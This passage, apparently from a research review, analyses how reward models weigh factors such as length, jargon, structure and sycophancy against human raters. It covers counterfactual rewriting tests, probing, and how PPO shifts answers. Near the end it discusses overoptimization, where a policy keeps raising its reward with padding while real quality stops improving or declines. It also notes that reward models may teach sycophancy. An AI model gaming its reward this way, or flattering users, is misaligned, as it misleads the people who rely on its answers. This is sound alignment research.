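| Tulu 2.5 (13B reward model) | 0.511 | −0.156 | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.244 | 0.200 | 52.6% |

Every model in this table ranked factors more like people when judging than when writing, although for Mixtral the difference was tiny. The other two tasks have exceptions.

| Model | Academic questions, judge | Academic questions, writer | Document questions, judge | Document questions, writer |
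|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.944 | 0.556 | 0.778 | 0.600 |
| Tulu 2.5 (70B reward model) | 0.611 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Tulu 2.5 (13B reward model) | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.556 | 0.667 | −0.200 | 0.778 |

Mixtral came closer to people as a writer on both tasks. On document questions, the policy trained with the larger reward model was also further from people than the one trained with the smaller reward model, both as a judge and as a writer. (The paper's detailed factor scores for the Tulu policies on this task seem to have their judge and writer columns swapped. For the policy with the larger reward model, they reproduce the published taus only if we swap them back.)

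All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Problems with the writing scores

PROFILE handles ties differently for judges and writers, which could explain part of the gap between them. For judges, it leaves out pairs in which both summaries have the same amount of a factor. For writers, it keeps these pairs and counts them as ties, which pulls the score towards zero.

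This hardly affects length, because two summaries rarely have the same number of words. But intent alignment is either yes or no, and nearly all of a capable model's five summaries may match the intent of the post. If 80% of GPT-4o's pairs were tied on intent, its score for intent could not exceed 0.20, no matter how consistently it linked intent with quality. Leaving out those ties, as PROFILE does for judges, would raise the measured score from 0.142 to 0.71. That change alone would raise GPT-4o's tau as a writer from 0.156 to 0.289.

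The 80% is hypothetical, since the paper doesn't report how often summaries were tied on intent. The people's scores almost certainly follow the rule for judges, because otherwise a score of 0.596 would require two summaries to differ in intent at least 60% of the time.

It's also unclear how well asking a model for answers of different quality reveals what it prioritizes when it writes normally. Oh and colleagues used the measured factors to compare each model's ordinary summaries with those it wrote for scores of 1 to 5. The ordinary summaries were most similar to those written for a score of 5, which supports the method. But for the Tulu policy with the larger reward model, the similarity was 0.863 for a score of 5 and 0.831 for a score of 1. Its best and worst summaries differed little by this measure, so comparing them may not reveal much about its priorities.

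*Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the version published in conference proceedings, reports another check. The researchers calculated the probability a model assigned to each of its graded summaries. These probabilities rose with the intended score, with correlations of 0.975 for Llama and 0.82 for Mixtral. The researchers did not report this check for the Tulu policies, the only models in the study compared with their own reward models.

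A small experiment complicates the claim that models overvalue length. The researchers hired new raters to compare model-written summaries of 30 posts, with three pairs per post for each model and three raters per pair. In 75.6% of Llama's pairs, most raters preferred the higher-scoring summary. Llama's factor score for length as a writer was 0.995, so its higher-scoring summary was almost always the longer one. The raters must therefore have chosen the longer summary about three-quarters of the time, which corresponds to a factor score for length of about 0.5, compared with 0.257 in the original human data.

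The researchers conclude that overall choices can hide a mismatch on individual factors. But people may have liked these longer summaries because they were better. If so, part of the mismatch comes from comparing how people judged one set of summaries with how models wrote another. The pairs of summaries in the original data also differed in other ways, and different people judged them.

### What tau leaves out

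With only ten factors, tau is a coarse measure. Swapping two neighboring factors changes it by 0.044. Two random rankings would have a tau of at least 0.511, positive or negative, just under 5% of the time, so the Tulu policy with the smaller reward model, used as a judge, only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The policy with the larger reward model scored 0.133 higher, which is equivalent to reversing the order of three of the 45 pairs of factors.

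None of the taus for writing summaries reaches the threshold, so we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-4o's priorities when writing (0.156) are closer to people's than Llama's (0.111).

The ten factors also contain less information than ten independent ones would. In model-written summaries, length was strongly correlated with the number of facts, and the number of facts with coverage of the post. A judge that gave length too much weight would probably have high scores for all three.

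More seriously, tau doesn't measure the size of the scores. A judge that copied the raters' choice in 10% of pairs and chose at random in the rest would agree with the raters only 55% of the time, and each of its factor scores would be a tenth of theirs. But the order of the factors would be the same, so with enough data its tau would be 1.

The Tulu policies come close to this. As a judge, the one with the smaller reward model had no factor score above 0.114, while people's highest was 0.596. Its tau of 0.511 describes the order of some very weak tendencies. (Some of its low scores may come from calling ties, which PROFILE counts against every factor.)

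Weak tendencies are also hard to rank reliably. With 1,000 pairs of summaries, chance alone would typically move a factor score by about 0.03. With Mixtral as the judge, the scores for formality, length, fluency, coverage and number of facts all lay between 0.038 and 0.073, so a new sample of that size could easily rank these five factors differently.

The study claims that judges with similar pairwise agreement can have different priorities, citing Mixtral and the Tulu policy with the smaller reward model. Both agreed with people on about 52% of summary pairs, but Mixtral's tau was 0.244 and the Tulu policy's was 0.511. This example is not convincing, given how weak the tendencies were. The two may also have differed more in pairwise agreement than these figures suggest. On 200 pairs from another experiment, before the researchers changed anything, Mixtral agreed with people 65.1% of the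 time, compared with 52.9% for the Tulu policy.

The academic questions provide better evidence. Five models agreed with people on between 84.4% and 84.6% of pairs, but their taus ranged from 0.556 to 0.889. With nine factors, the lowest tau means that eight pairs of factors were in the wrong order, and the highest means that two were. Models that agree with people equally often can apparently rank factors differently, though here too the scores were low and several were close together.

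### PROFILE's direct test of reward models

The results so far compare people with language models. The 2024 preprint also briefly tests the two reward models behind the Tulu policies on the Reddit summaries, but it shows the taus only as bars in a chart. Both reward models' factor rankings were closer to people's than those of the policies trained on them, whether the policies were judging or writing. The 70-billion-parameter reward model's rankings were also closer to people's than the 13-billion-parameter model's.

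The smaller reward model's tau must be above 0.511 and the larger one's above 0.644, because the corresponding policies had those taus when used as judges. Each reward model therefore put at least three-quarters of the pairs of factors in the same order as people did.

The test can't establish Oh and colleagues' conclusion that the misalignment "doesn't stem from the RMs [reward models] themselves". If the conclusion were right, developers would need to look for the problem in PPO or in how policies write.

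The reward models were probably trained on preferences from GPT-4, not from human raters. The names of the Tulu versions in the study contain the abbreviation "uf", which matches the reward models that Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences. The test therefore measures how closely these models match the people who rated Reddit summaries, not whether a reward model picks up the priorities of its own raters.

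A high tau would not be surprising in this case. GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, had a tau of 0.822 as a judge of these summaries. A reward model that closely imitated GPT-4 might reach a similar tau without being trained on any human choices.

Even if the labels had come from people, a reward model could rank every factor correctly and still cause the policy to overvalue length. People ranked length fifth for summaries. A reward model could also rank it fifth but give it twice as much weight as people do, and tau would be the same. PPO responds to the size of the reward, which tau does not measure, so even a small error in a weight could have a large effect on the policy.

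The researchers didn't test the policies before PPO either, so we can't tell whether a policy learned to write longer summaries during PPO or already did so. Length was also the top factor for all the other models when they wrote summaries, including some with entirely different training. The Tulu policies' scores for length, 0.512 and 0.620, were lower than those of GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini and Mixtral.

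The test also compares different tasks, because the reward models judged existing summaries while the policies, when tested as writers, wrote new ones. GPT-4o shows a large gap between the two tasks within a single model. Whatever causes this gap could also cause one between a reward model and a policy's writing, and the different treatment of ties would make the latter gap larger.

The comparison with policies as judges avoids some of these problems because people, reward models and policies all judged the same summaries. It supports the narrower conclusion that a reward model that only scores answers ranks factors somewhat more like people do than a policy judging by written instructions does. This conclusion still rests on only two reward models and one task. The policies' results suggest that a larger reward model might not help on every task, since the policy with the larger one did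 worse on document questions.

The proceedings version leaves out the reward model test and the conclusion the researchers drew from it. It focuses on the difference between judging and writing and on ways to use a model's judgments to improve its writing. Anyone citing PROFILE as evidence about reward models therefore has to rely on the preprint.

### Measuring the size of the weights

Unlike a ranking, a regression can show how much each factor changes the reward. *SEAL* (2024) applies this to a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and the HH-RLHF comparisons. It marks which features each text has, then uses regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the reward. The paper calls this number the feature imprint.

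Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09, so a harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one whose other features were the same. The other features that raised the reward most were protecting privacy, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment.

If two texts differ only in harmlessness and the harmless one scores 2.09 points higher, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose it 89% of the time.

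To find out whether this is too much or too little, researchers need the corresponding weight for the raters, which they can estimate with a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the same features.

This regression estimates log-odds, and a difference in reward is also a prediction of log-odds, so both sets of weights have the same units. In an invented example, suppose the weights are as follows:

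| Feature | Rater weight | Reward model weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Longer | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Raters weight harmlessness four times as heavily as length, while the reward model weights it only twice as heavily. Under the reward model, a policy could therefore make up for a harmful answer with two units of extra length instead of four. A comparison of rankings alone would miss this difference and show perfect agreement, because the raters and the reward model both rank harmlessness first.

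The ratio between two weights is more informative than their absolute size. If the reward model's only error is overconfidence, all its weights will be too large by the same proportion, so their ratios will still match the raters'. Unmeasured factors also tend to shrink the raters' weights in a logistic regression, which can make a faithful reward model look overconfident.

The regression also needs to compare only answers that share a prompt. Scores for different prompts have arbitrary offsets, and harmful answers are more common for certain kinds of prompt. If a reward model happened to give low scores to every answer about weapons, a regression that mixed prompts could wrongly attribute those scores to the answers' harmfulness.

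*SEAL* measures alignment resistance, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the text that people rejected. This happened in more than a quarter of cases, even after the reward model had trained on the dataset.

Two people who compare answers also disagree about a quarter of the time in the datasets from Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues. HH-RLHF combines comparisons made under two different sets of instructions, so no single score could match all of them. A reward model with the right weights could therefore disagree with raters this often if the raters make mistakes.

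A pattern in the disagreements between the reward model and the raters would suggest that they weigh factors differently. If the raters' mistakes are random, the reward model's choices in these pairs should not favor any factor, after accounting for the weight that raters give it. If the reward model picks the longer answer in most of these pairs, for example, it probably gives length too much weight.

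All these methods depend on having the right list of factors. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* draws its list from two sources. GPT-4o proposed criteria after reading 90 samples in small batches. Three engineers also reviewed 30 samples from each dataset and explained their choices in detail, and a language model combined their explanations into general criteria. A list written only by a language model could miss factors that engineers care about, and the reward model might be ignoring those same factors.

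### Recognizing a factor and rewarding it

A reward model can give a factor too little weight because it can't detect the factor, or because it detects it but the factor doesn't affect its score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark for examining the first possibility. It tests what information is in a reward model's internal representations, which are the long lists of numbers that the scalar head turns into a score.

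Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary language model used as a baseline, was 75.2% accurate on the easier version of the benchmark. Reward models did worse on the harder version, which requires finer distinctions, though their accuracy for harmlessness and coherence hardly fell. None ranked near the top for every quality. The paper suggests that the training data may have concentrated on some qualities and covered others too little, or that balancing several at once is difficult with current training methods.

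These results limit what a reward model could reward, but they do not show how much weight it gives each factor. If one number in the representation tracked accuracy perfectly but the scalar head multiplied it by zero, a test of the representation would detect accuracy perfectly, even though accuracy had no effect on the model's scores.

A reward model that can't detect accuracy may still appear to reward it if accurate answers tend to be longer or better organized.

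### Priorities inherited from pretraining

A reward model's priorities come from raters' choices and also from the pretrained language model it starts from, which already associates some words and ideas more strongly than others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests whether these tendencies survive training on human comparisons.

The researchers gave reward models a question and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer, which ranked all one-token answers by reward. They then used tools from psycholinguistics, the study of how language relates to thought, to identify the values that the high-scoring words expressed. Reward models built on Meta's Llama had different value biases from those built on Google's Gemma.

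The researchers traced these differences back to the language models. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma gave different probabilities to the same words, and so did the original pretrained versions. A difference in log probability can itself serve as a reward:

implicit reward of a word = log P(word in Llama) − log P(word in Gemma)

If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.02 and Gemma gives it 0.01, the implicit reward is log 2, or about 0.69. DPO relies on the same relationship between probability ratios and rewards. The implicit rewards showed the same pattern of biases as the real reward models.

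Public reward models differ in many ways, including the comparisons they were trained on. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and found the inherited biases again.

This experiment provides evidence against the claim that reward models weight factors as raters do, without measuring the raters' weights. If two reward models learn from the same choices but weight factors differently, at least one of them must weight factors differently from the raters.

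A likely explanation is that the comparisons leave many weights undetermined. Training does little to change a tendency that doesn't affect which answer scores higher in the training pairs, so the reward model keeps the tendency it started with. More varied comparisons should reduce the problem, but only for values that differ between the answers raters see.

Raters usually compare paragraphs rather than one-token answers. A reward model's preference for certain words could have a large effect on its score for a single word but almost none on its score for a full answer, where accuracy, length and structure also matter. The biases are therefore better evidence of where a reward model's priorities come from than of how much the biases change its choices in practice.

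Biases that a reward model inherits from its base model may still matter for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that some high-scoring reward models gave poor results when they came from a different base model than the policy, which is a reason to use the same base for both. But the two could then share inherited biases, in which case the reward model would be unlikely to correct the policy's biases and might reinforce them.

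## Testing what drives a reward model's score

Factor scores and regressions, such as those in PROFILE and *SEAL*, depend on how factors vary together in existing answers, and an unmeasured factor can distort their results. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a dataset in which negative texts also contain more typos. On that dataset, a reward model that penalizes typos but ignores sentiment would seem to penalize negative sentiment.

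Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the answers themselves. A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer meant to differ in only one factor. If nothing else has changed, any difference in reward must come from that factor.

The two approaches can give opposite impressions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then created pairs in which a language model had added jargon to one version of an answer and removed it from the other. New raters chose the version with jargon in 20.9% of these pairs. The different questions and raters could explain some of the gap, but jargon in ordinary answers may also accompany expertise, which people like.

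### Making a counterfactual pair

A full test has four steps:

1. Rewrite an answer to change one factor.
2. Check that everything else stayed the same.
3. Score both versions with the reward model.
4. Ask people which version they prefer.

Without the human judgments, the test shows what the reward model responds to, but not whether people respond in the same way.

Language models now do most of the rewriting, which makes large tests cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. Researchers typically instruct the model to make one change, such as making the answer longer, and to change nothing else.

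Changing one feature of a response without changing others is often impossible. Extra words, for example, usually add meaning. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with a sentence about exercise improving heart health, strengthening muscles and reducing stress. The longer version mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, so it is also more specific and more technical. In their example of vagueness, the vague version has labeled headings and the specific version is continuous prose, so a reward model might score the vague version higher only because of the headings.

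Some factors don't apply to every answer. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The final version was about folding clothes so that they were "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them.

### Edits made by people

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2020 with their human-edited summaries. The paper's appendix separates the edits by length:

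| Effect of the edit | Reward model chose edited version | People chose edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the edits that shortened summaries. The larger reward model matched people on improvements that added words but missed some that removed them.

The editors fixed whatever seemed wrong, so their edits don't isolate a single factor. One edit changed a summary from saying that the writer didn't like a girl to saying that he still did, and the reward rose by 0.64. Another corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the reward fell by 0.64.

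The researchers also built pairs in which one summary had a known fault. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher than a version with people's roles reversed in 97.4% of pairs. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title printed twice in only 58.4% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

Another test used posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories instead of asking for advice. About two-thirds of the time, the smaller reward model scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end. Posts elsewhere in the data often ask for advice, so the model may have learned to reward the question even when it doesn't suit the post.

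### Correcting the rewriter's errors

A language model asked to change one factor in an answer also tends to tidy the answer up. GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing else, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of the factor with the effect of the tidying. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the answer a second time to restore the factor's original value, then compare the two rewrites.

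One test looked at whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect a reward model's score. Typos were added only to reviews that did start with a vowel, including one that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

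Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that opening vowels sharply lower the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

RATE averages these differences over many answers. Each difference is the reward of the version with the factor minus the reward of the version without it, and both versions are rewrites.

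The correction makes a large difference for length. One short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, it scored 0.163. The estimated effect of the extra length is 0.040 with a single rewrite but 0.010 with RATE. Across the eight randomly chosen length examples printed in the paper, the average effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE.

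Eight examples are too few to rely on, but the full results agree with them. Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the naive method, which subtracts the average reward of short answers from that of long ones without rewriting any of them. The naive method found much larger length effects than RATE did in several leading reward models. The researchers suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove this bias. By RATE's estimate, the model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have begun to penalize complexity instead.

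RATE gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the factor. We can then write the reward of a rewritten answer as:

reward = effect of the factor + effect of unwanted changes

The unwanted changes have the same average effect in both rewrites, so subtracting one reward from the other removes them.

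Typo correction fits these assumptions well, because GPT-4o corrects typos whatever else it is changing. Length fits them less well, because a language model may add examples when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and RATE counts the value of the examples as part of the value of length.

### Comparing reward models with people on the same pairs

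Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge rewritten answers, which Reber and colleagues had not done. They used RATE's double rewriting to create 100 pairs for each of five factors: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view.

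| Factor | Reward models chose version with more of it | People chose version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Structure had by far the largest effect on the reward models' scores, but people liked it just as much. The scores went against the human majority on only 12.6% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any factor. Someone who tested only the reward models might have concluded that structure was their worst bias.

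The reward models scored the version with jargon higher slightly less than half the time. Most people strongly dislike jargon, so the models penalized it too little.

The length result is compatible with RATE's finding that length has little effect. Choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time is a fairly mild preference. It counts as a large error here because people usually preferred the shorter version when the extra words were mostly padding. The two studies also tested different reward models.

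Across all five factors, the reward models contradicted the majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, since even a reward model that always chose the shorter version would contradict people on 33.7% of the length pairs. The raters also disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three raters choosing at random between the two versions would average 75%. Agreement was only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, perhaps partly because raters could also vote for a tie. People preferred shorter answers overall but seem to have disagreed about which pairs were exceptions.

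The gap for jargon is harder to dismiss. Always choosing the plainer version would contradict people on only 20.9% of pairs, but the reward models contradicted them on more than half, which is about what we would expect if the models' choices were unrelated to people's.

The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs. This result is less certain, because the questions required knowledge of language research and three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing, judged the answers. The vague versions may also have had more headings or lists, which the reward models strongly favored.

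For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who train a reward model on such judgments, as many now do, could therefore teach it to reward sycophancy more than people would.

None of these results directly compares a reward model with its own raters. The people who judged the counterfactual pairs lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and had not produced the training data, which combined several datasets. Some of the gap may reflect differences between these people and the original raters.

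### Testing both directions and whole choices

Adding a factor can change the reward by a different amount than removing it. For example, making an unhelpful answer helpful might raise the reward by more than making a helpful answer unhelpful would lower it. RATE can estimate the two effects separately.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. The method proposes explanations for each pair of answers, then uses a language model to rewrite answers to add or remove the feature in each explanation. An explanation passes in full only if both adding and removing the feature change the reward as predicted. Because the method proposes explanations for each pair, it could find factors that aren't on a researcher's fixed list.

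A feature can affect the score without changing which answer scores higher. *DynaCF* (2026) checks for such a change by rewriting only the preferred answer in an ordinary preference pair, keeping its content but neutralizing features such as formatting, wordiness and tone. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.8 points more than the rejected one. If its lead falls to 0.3 after the rewrite, the surface features accounted for 0.5 points of the original lead. If the rewritten answer scores lower than the rejected one, those features determined which answer came out ahead.

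### Changes that should make no difference

Researchers can also alter both answers in ways that should leave their ranking the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to items from RewardBench, including paraphrasing answers and adding typos or spaces around punctuation marks. All ten highly ranked reward models they tested were less accurate on the altered items.

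In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the reward models' accuracy from more than 95% to as low as 73%. The models had apparently used the format to identify the correct solution.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model on human ratings from Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Its accuracy across all the changes fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary conversations and from 86.6% to 65.9% on coding and math. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points in each case.

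These changes affected some reward models more than others. Of the seven models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A model's rank therefore depends partly on incidental details of the benchmark's wording and format.

Human raters did not judge the altered items, so the benchmark shows that irrelevant changes affect the reward, but not that they would affect people less. Typos might change some people's choices too, and few raters could read the prompts that one change encodes by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

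### Reading a factor from the model's internal representation

Probing examines what information the reward model has about unaltered answers. *Probing Preference Representations* does this with MRMBench, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The researchers run a prompt and answer through a trained reward model and take the model's internal representation of them. Without changing the reward model, they train a small classifier to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless, from that representation. They train a separate classifier for each quality on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled answers and test it on about 1,000 others.

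The easy version of the benchmark has two labels for each quality. The highest-scoring reward model in the published results, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6%. The Llama baseline, which is the same size but had no reward training, averaged 75.2%. The table's last column gives the results for a much smaller reward model.

| Quality | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
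| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | 75.2% | 79.6% | 74.4% |

Reward training adds only 4.4 points, and harmlessness accounts for about two-fifths of that gain. The instruction-tuned model already contained most of the information the classifiers could find. So even if a classifier can read correctness from a reward model, the reward model may not have learned about correctness from raters.

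Reward training could still have had a large effect on the model's priorities despite the small gain. If the language model can already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, training only has to set how much the scalar head rewards the difference. This could change the scores completely without making correctness any easier to decode.

The accuracy figures also have a problem. UltraRM-13B has almost exactly the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, though in a different order, despite being more than six times its size. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers for both models gave nearly every answer the same label, and that one row of the table has its columns in the wrong order. In that case, always guessing the most common label would score about 74% on average, and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B would clearly beat that strategy only for harmlessness.

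This explanation isn't certain, because it requires the test set to be more lopsided than the helpfulness labels the paper describes as fairly balanced, at about 42% and 58%. A classifier trained on balanced labels could also learn real information and still score lower than constant guessing on a lopsided test set. Publishing the score for constant guessing would resolve much of this uncertainty.

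In principle, a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. The classifier processes the same numbers as the scalar head, in the same way. If a factor reliably changed the reward, the reward would contain information about that factor, and a well-trained classifier should be able to find it. If such a classifier finds nothing, the factor probably has little direct effect on the score.

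### Whether probing predicts results after PPO

The researchers also tested whether reward models with higher probing accuracy produce better policies. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, then used each one to train the same policy with PPO. For all six qualities, the correlation between accuracy on the harder version of MRMBench and the policies' win rates was above 0.8.

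With only ten reward models, the true value behind a correlation of 0.8 could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. The reward models also differed in size and amount of training data, both of which could improve every quality at once. A larger model trained on more comparisons might encode harmlessness better and also produce a more coherent policy, without one causing the other. To show that probing measures something specific, the harmlessness probe would have to predict the policy's harmlessness better than the other five probes do.

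The choice of reward models may also make the correlation look more useful than it is. All ten came from the same family as the policy, so the experiment largely avoided the mismatches between reward model and policy that Malik and colleagues found.

The paper also proposes grouping the representations of answers that have the same label for a given quality, finding the center of each group and measuring how close a new answer is to each center. The researchers interpret closeness to the centers for harmlessness, for example, as a sign that the reward depends on harmlessness. But an answer about a pipe bomb could be close to those centers just because of its topic, and closeness doesn't measure how the scalar head uses the representation.

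The distances may still help identify unreliable rewards. When the researchers left out answers that were far from every center during PPO, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with about 57% for standard PPO and 54.3% when they left out the same number of answers at random. Unusual answers may be harder for the reward model to score, whichever factors it relies on.

### From encoding a factor to weighting it as people do

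These tests support three different claims about a factor:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model encodes the factor | A classifier that clearly beats guessing | Harmlessness in MRMBench |
| The factor affects the score | A change in reward when only the factor changes | Answer format in reWordBench |
| The factor affects the score as much as it affects people | Human choices on the same pairs, compared with the size of the change in reward | No complete example in these studies |

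Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to testing the last claim, but they count only which version scored higher. A reward model could score the structured version higher as often as people prefer it and still give it far too large an advantage. Reber and colleagues measure how much the score changes, but they have no human choices to compare that change with.

Combining the two methods would give a direct comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that matches a given share of choices is:

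matching score difference = log(share choosing the altered version / share choosing the other version)

If, in each pair, 33.7% of people choose the longer version, the reward model should score it log(0.663 / 0.337), or 0.68 points, lower than the shorter one. If 20.9% choose the version with jargon, it should score 1.33 points lower. A reward model that matched these choices would penalize the added jargon about twice as much as the added length.

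Researchers would need individual votes for this calculation, because taking the majority of three votes exaggerates a lopsided preference. They would also need pairs that differ in the ways PPO changes answers. PPO may lengthen answers in small steps, with words that are partly useful, so adding 200 words of padding may not show how a reward model scores those changes.

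## What PPO does to the balance of factors

A reward model could match people's choices on every counterfactual pair and still produce a policy with a different balance of factors. The reward model sets how much one more unit of each factor is worth, but how far PPO moves a factor also depends on how much the policy's answers already vary in it.

### How far each factor moves

At the optimum, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), apart from a constant. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of independent factors. Among the reference policy's answers to one prompt, a factor f follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. If its weight is w, the best policy gives each value of f a probability proportional to:

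exp(−(f − μ)² / 2v) × exp(w × f / β)

Completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(f − μ − wv/β)² / 2v). This is the same bell curve in a new position, so:

change in mean = weight × variance / β

A reward model might give intent (whether the answer serves the user's purpose) twice the weight of length when scoring a policy whose answers vary little in intent but a lot in length.

| | Intent | Length |
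|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Change in mean | 0.15 / β | 1.2 / β |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.3 / β | 0.6 / β |
| Share of the gain in reward | 20% | 80% |

PPO changes length eight times as much as intent, or twice as much when measured in standard deviations, even though length has half the weight of intent in the reward. Length also accounts for four-fifths of the gain in reward.

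Ranking the reward model's priorities on a set of comparisons might not reveal this. If the answers in those comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.5 for both factors, intent would affect the scores twice as much as length and would rank first. But the policy's answers have four times that spread in length. To predict what PPO will do, researchers therefore need to measure how much each factor varies among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

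Longer answers are not necessarily a mistake here. If raters really give length a weight of 0.3, they prefer longer answers, and lengthening answers pleases them most for a given KL penalty. But a factor's variance also multiplies any error in its weight. If the raters' true weight for length is 0.2 rather than 0.3, the policy moves length 0.4/β too far. An error of the same size in the weight for intent moves intent only 0.025/β too far.

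Changing β doesn't help with the balance, because it divides every shift by the same number.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real factors are not independent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, under a strong KL penalty, the average of any behavior changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. (Their β is the inverse of the coefficient used here.) A factor with no weight can therefore change. If jargon has a weight of 0 but a covariance of 1 with length, it rises by 0.3/β in the example, twice as much as intent.

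Many factors also have a maximum value. Intent may be a yes-or-no matter, with a variance of 0.25 if half the answers serve the user's purpose. With β at 1, that share rises from 50% to 65%, as the formula predicts. With β at 0.05, the formula predicts a rise of 300 percentage points, which is impossible. Nearly every answer would serve the purpose, and intent could add nothing more to the reward, while the policy could keep adding words up to the length limit.

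At that β, the formula puts the new average length 12 standard deviations above the old one. The reference policy almost never produces answers that long, so the bell curve and the reward model's weights may not hold for them. PPO usually stops well short of the optimum. It also changes parameters that affect every prompt, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately.

### A wrong weight that the training data hides

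The effects described so far can occur even if the reward model is correct. A different problem arises when the reward model gives a factor the wrong weight, but the error makes no visible difference until the policy's answers change.

The reward model in the earlier example scored only length, although raters cared only about facts. The error hardly showed, because length and facts had a correlation of 0.95. Early in PPO training, this reward model might work well. As long as the correlation holds in the policy's answers, raising length by one standard deviation raises the number of facts by 0.95 standard deviations.

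But the policy will eventually have no relevant facts left to add, and any further length will be padding. The reward will keep rising while the answers stop improving, or get worse if readers dislike padding. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons will stay the same throughout, because the answers in those comparisons date from before PPO.

### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen predicted quality rise while people's opinion of the summaries fell. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how this divergence depends on the amount of optimization.

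Tracing the full curve with human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO to train a policy against a proxy, usually without a KL penalty, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

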